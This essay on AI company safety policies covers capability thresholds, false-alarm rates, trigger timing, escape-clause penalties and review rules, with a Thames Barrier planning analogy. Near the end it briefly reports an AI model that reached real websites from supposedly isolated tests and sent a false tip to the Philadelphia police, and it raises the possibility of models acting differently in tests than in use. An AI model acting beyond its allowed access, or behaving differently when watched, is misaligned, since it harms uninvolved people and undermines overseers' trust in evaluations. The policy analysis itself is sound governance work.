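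A risk threshold makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an alarming result, that the risk was acceptable all along. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must keep its estimate below a limit has a reason to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds. For example, a company would decide how much of an increase in the chance of a biological attack is acceptable, work out which model capabilities would cause a larger increase, and test for those capabilities. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute only as a first filter for models that need a closer look. They also think regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the answer depends on how people weigh harms against benefits.

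Capability thresholds are easier to test, but a company can easily pick the wrong ones. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes five criteria for choosing them:

- There is a plausible way for the ability to cause harm.
- Reducing the risk could require difficult safeguards. A company can apply easy ones immediately, without a trigger.
- Without those safeguards, there is a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or at least a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion.
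- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a test.
- The ability might emerge fairly soon.

The damage criterion excludes many abilities. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is very useful for fraud. Early incidents might lead banks to improve their fraud detection before the losses became enormous, so this ability might not qualify.

Karnofsky would pair each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. In one example, a model guides an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passed might still be safe, but companies would have no practical way to test whether it was, so Karnofsky thinks they should assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly. That gives them a rule for part of the zone of ambiguity. But such tests are slow and expensive,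 and companies may release newer models before the results arrive.

Abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR rates models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five hours to 66. If a company had promised to act at 30 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had reached that threshold.

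METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially at some tasks but are weaker where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A trigger based only on tasks that a computer can score might therefore exaggerate how close a model is to replacing researchers.

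Including other evidence makes the trigger harder to check. METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one programming task and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. A company could reduce the influence of persuasion by fixing the questions in advance and having several people score the answers separately.

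### Where to set the level

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose 5 percent of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or 32 percent, are dangerous.

A flag raises the probability of danger from 5 percent to 32 percent, and a pass lowers it to about 0.6 percent. The test is therefore useful, though managers might decide otherwise after a few false alarms. Because acting is justified when *p* × *H* > *C*, the company should respond to a flag whenever the harm is more than about three times the cost of responding.

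Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 49 of the 50 dangerous models but flag 285 safe ones. The company would respond 194 more times to catch four more dangerous models, which is worthwhile only if the harm from missing one is more than 48 times the cost of a response. So a cheap response can have a much lower threshold than an expensive one.

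A second test can reduce false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, about 81 percent of the models that fail both tests are dangerous. A model that fails the first and passes the second has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, the same as before testing. However, the second test adds little if both share a flaw, which may happen if questions from both leaked into the training data. A company that keeps retesting until a model passes learns even less.

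Nobody knows these rates for real AI models, so any level is partly a guess. A company can still record how many of its alarms turn out to be false and adjust the level accordingly.

### How early to act

Safeguards take time to build, so a trigger set at the dangerous level comes too late. If ability doubles every four months and safeguards take eight months, ability will double twice while engineers are working. They have to start when a model is at a quarter of the dangerous level. More generally, if *L* is the time needed to prepare and *D* is the doubling time,

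trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(*L*/*D*).

If ability doubles every two months, it doubles four times in eight months, so the trigger must be set at a sixteenth of the dangerous level. A company that left it at a quarter would have four months to do eight months' work. This could happen without anyone changing the policy, since METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025.

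Gaps between tests require a further margin. With a four-month doubling time and a test every four months, a model just below the trigger at one test could reach twice that level by the next, so the trigger should be set at an eighth instead of a quarter. Measurement error can matter even more. The range of five to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 covers nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the four-month rate.

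The calculation also requires a measure that can meaningfully double, such as the length of a task. But on a biology test with a passing score of 80, a score of 20 doesn't indicate a quarter of the danger. For abilities measured by test scores, a company has to choose an easier task that models are likely to master first.

Early triggers are hard to defend inside a company, because a model at a sixteenth of the dangerous level looks harmless. So it makes sense for an early trigger to start only preparation, like the readiness trigger for the floods in Bangladesh. AI might shorten the preparation too. If it halved both the doubling time and the time needed to build safeguards, the trigger could stay at a quarter of the dangerous level. But faster engineering won't make a laboratory trial with human volunteers go twice as fast.

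### Who decides and what follows

A named body can set aside a presumptive trigger only by recording its reasons. This kind of trigger suits cases where people may later learn something important that nobody could write into the condition. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

Exceptions to a presumptive trigger can become routine, as they did when one NASA manager waived the same launch constraint for six flights in a row. A company can guard against this by limiting each exception to one model and letting someone who doesn't run the release decide. It can also require each exception to be justified with new evidence, such as evidence that the test questions leaked and the model failed a fresh set. Having seen similar scores before would not be enough.

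Outside adjudicators can relieve the pressure on staff not to declare a threshold met, but their independence is hard to secure. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, which removes one motive to please the company, but Anthropic could still review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. An adjudicator's job is easier if the question is narrow. A panel of biologists can decide whether a model has met a written condition much more reliably than whether a company should release the model. A legislature could protect the panel's independence by choosing its members, or at least by stopping the company from replacing them after an unwelcome decision.

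If a trigger only requires people to meet and decide, they can keep putting off the decision by asking for more data. A deadline with a default would help. For instance, if the group hasn't decided within ten days, the company postpones the release until it does.

A company can also combine these approaches in a graded response, so that it doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and stopping everything. For the pathogen test, the stages might look like this:

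| Evidence | Response | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes an easier test that should come well before the danger | Start building safeguards and hire outside testers | The head of safety, with written reasons |
| A model scores above 80 on the pathogen test | Hold the release for up to 30 days and run a second test with new questions | The board, with published reasons |
| The second test confirms the result | Release the model only with the safeguards in place | An outside panel |
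| The model guides amateurs through a harmless task as hard as making a weapon | Assume the model is dangerous, and withhold it until outside attackers have failed to defeat the safeguards | Nobody at the company |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern follows from the false-alarm calculation. Responses that impose little burden need little evidence, and exceptions get harder to obtain as the evidence gets stronger. People may linger on the comfortable early stages, much as bank regulators preferred informal talks with weak banks, so each stage needs a condition for moving to the next. Extra stages that don't change what anyone does only cause confusion, as the WHO's influenza phases did.

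### What an escape clause should cost

An escape clause can make a promise more believable, since few people expect a company to keep a promise that would ruin it. But it is hard to ensure that the company uses the clause only when it should.

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann modeled a government that hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can dismiss the banker, but doing so harms the government. In normal times that harm would outweigh the gain, so the banker can keep inflation low. In an extreme crisis the government would dismiss a banker who refused to change policy, so the banker gives way. The government gets most of the benefit of a firm promise and keeps some flexibility for extreme crises.

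The earlier cost example shows how much the size of the penalty for skipping a safeguard matters. The safeguard costs 10, the harm is 100, and the probability of danger in four equally likely cases is 0.02, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60. Managers feel the safeguard's cost as four times its real size. Suppose they can now skip the safeguard only by paying a penalty to someone else, such as a fund for outside safety research, so that the penalty isn't a loss to society as a whole.

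| Penalty for skipping the safeguard | Cases in which managers skip it | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 0.02, 0.15 and 0.30 | 14.25 |
| 10 to 25 | 0.02 and 0.15 | 9.25 |
| 25 to 38 | 0.02 | 8 |
| Above 38 | None | 10 |

With a small penalty, the managers do what they would have done with no trigger. With a very large one, they never use the clause, so the trigger is as rigid as one without it. A penalty between 25 and 38 gives the same result as unbiased judgment, even though the managers are still just as biased. But the right penalty depends on how strong the temptation is. If the cost felt only twice its real size, a penalty of 30 would be too high, because managers would apply the safeguard even in the case that didn't need it.

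Most companies would lose reputation rather than money if they overrode a trigger, and that penalty is unpredictable. Lohmann later observed that some broken commitments damage an institution's credibility, while others go unnoticed or matter too little for anyone to object. Many people objected when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but few outsiders will follow every change to a deadline. A policy can make the penalty more dependable by requiring a public notice within a few days, a recorded board vote, and an outside review of the next model.

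Escape clauses can also help cause the emergencies they are meant for. Economists noticed this with fixed exchange rates. If traders expect a government to give up its promised rate, interest rates rise, which makes the rate more painful to defend and the government more likely to give it up. A clause that lets a company drop its safeguards when a rival does could work in a similar way. The rival might expect the company to use the clause, see little point in holding back, and release a system without safeguards, which would meet the clause's condition. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival limits this problem, because the rival's release can't justify dropping every safeguard.

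### How a trigger should end

Tests go out of date, so every trigger needs a review deadline and, at least as important, a rule for what happens if nobody does the review. An emergency ban introduced after a frightening incident should lapse unless the government renews it, since the public's fear may outlast the danger. But a safeguard against a known danger should remain until the company adopts a replacement, because otherwise the company could get rid of it by doing nothing.

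A company could also let stricter rules take effect immediately but delay looser ones, say by 90 days. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it activated ASL-3. With such a delay, the old standard would still have applied at activation. But the delay would also keep a mistaken requirement in force for three months.

The company also needs a way to end its response to a particular alarm. In the false-alarm example, about two-thirds of the flagged models are safe, so a quick and reliable way to clear them would prevent a lot of unnecessary delay. It would also lower *C*, so the company could justify a more sensitive trigger.

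The response should end at a lower level than the one that started it. If a company delays a model that scores 80 and can release it once it scores 79, it will be tempted to make trivial changes and test again. A better condition might be a score below 65 on new questions, or a set number of hours in which outside attackers fail to defeat the safeguards. The company would also need a limit on retests, since with enough attempts a dangerous model could pass by luck.

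### Adaptive planning on the Thames

Planners have developed methods for revising a response as events unfold. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND created assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and identify those that are essential to it and liable to fail. They then choose signposts that would warn of a failure, take steps to make it less likely, and prepare in case it happens anyway. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a related method that maps possible sequences of actions. Each action has a point at which it will stop meeting the plan's goals, and the map shows which actions are still available after that.

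The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012, applies similar ideas to the flood defenses of London and the estuary, including the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that close against storm tides. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks indicators such as sea level, population and the condition of the defenses every five years. It updates the whole plan every ten years.

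Planners time the decision with a calculation much like the one for AI safeguards. A diagram in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* shows an indicator such as sea level projected forward to the point when London will need new defenses. Planners subtract the time needed for design and construction, then move the decision earlier to allow for uncertainty.

Some of the limits are numerical. According to Brand and Haigh in *Thames Estuary 2100*, the barrier should close no more than 50 times a year on average, because its operators need time for maintenance. Raising the river walls upstream reduces closures because the agency can then leave the gates open during higher tides.

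The Environment Agency is keeping seven options for the Thames Barrier's future open until 2040. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the agency will need rights to land for all seven until it chooses one. It also says that if climate projections change, the deadlines may move but the required heights of the defenses won't. An AI company could likewise let new evidence change the date by which it needs a safeguard, while making it much harder to change how strong the safeguard must be.

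The first full review brought several dates forward, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The deadline for raising the upstream defenses moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a barrier option from 2050 to 2040. The agency also found that planning the downstream upgrades would take 10 to 15 years instead of five, so the original plan had been wrong about its own response times as well as about the river.

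Even the revised dates may be too late. Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that senior officials have told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates are closing more often than expected. The plan had assumed 2070, and it allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation. A replacement by 2060 would therefore require a decision by 2030, and one by 2050 would have required a decision by 2020. The IET, an engineering institution, gives the expected cost as at least £20 billion.

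The monitoring did reveal the problem decades before the expected end of the barrier's life, and a fixed plan might have done worse. But keeping options open can become a respectable excuse for delaying an expensive choice. There is little evidence on how well such methods work. Oxera's *Adaptive planning for pathways through uncertainty* cites a 2021 review that found only 37 case studies of planning methods for deep uncertainty, 80 percent of which described what planners could do, not what they had done. AI also changes much faster than the sea, so if a company copied the Thames schedule of five-year checks, several generations of models would pass between checks.

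### Surprises that nobody listed

A policy can at least require someone to investigate when a danger appears that nobody had thought of, and assumption-based planning suggests how. An AI company's safety policy might assume that models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use, that test environments are cut off from the internet, and that rivals are at least three months behind. The company could publish these assumptions and promise a review whenever credible evidence contradicts one of them, whether or not a model has reached a capability threshold.

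Such a rule would have applied when Anthropic's supposedly isolated tests turned out to be connected to the internet. Reviewers could then have asked where else its models had unsupervised access to real websites, and might have found the false tip to the Philadelphia police sooner.

Some surprises won't contradict any listed assumption, so certain people should be able to demand a review on their own judgment. They might include any senior evaluator, the outside testers, or a small group of employees acting together. Within 72 hours, a group that includes someone from outside the product teams would record what happened, what harm could follow, whether that harm would be reversible, and what evidence would change their minds. If the harm could be irreversible, the company would pause the activity during the review.

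A broad right to call for reviews is easy to overuse. People could call for one to help them win an unrelated dispute over a product, or after every alarming headline. A short limit on the pause, perhaps seven days unless the reviewers extend it, would limit the disruption from a weak request. Punishing people for false alarms would be a worse solution, because most alarms worth raising about rare dangers turn out to be false.

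### Is a flexible trigger just discretion?

Skeptics can object that this flexibility gives the decision back to the people the trigger was supposed to restrain. If a panel can grant exceptions and a clause can excuse the company, the trigger may add paperwork but leave the decision discretionary. The objection is correct for some policies. In the penalty example, managers behaved as if there were no trigger when the penalty for skipping the safeguard was less than 10.

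But a real presumption against release changes the default when people are undecided. A tied vote or a missing report then delays the release instead of letting it go ahead. This matters most in ambiguous cases.

Outsiders can test how much a policy binds a company. They could write a dozen hypothetical cases, such as a high score on a test after some of its questions had leaked, and ask several people to predict from the published text alone what the company would have to do. If their predictions disagree widely, the policy leaves the outcome to discretion, whatever the company calls it.

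Outsiders could also check whether the company's reasons for making exceptions held up. For example, they could check whether the test questions really had leaked, and whether models released under an exception later showed the ability that the company had discounted. Simply counting the exceptions would be misleading, because if two-thirds of alarms are false, a careful panel with good information should set many of them aside. To make its reasons checkable, the company has to record them before the release and let someone outside read them.

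A rigid trigger doesn't avoid the problem, because a company that can't make an exception to its policy can still rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did. An exception for one model that carried a penalty would have left the rule in place for the next, but the same conflict could have arisen with every later model. An escape clause can handle an unusual case, but it can't fix a trigger whose normal response the company will never be willing to carry out.
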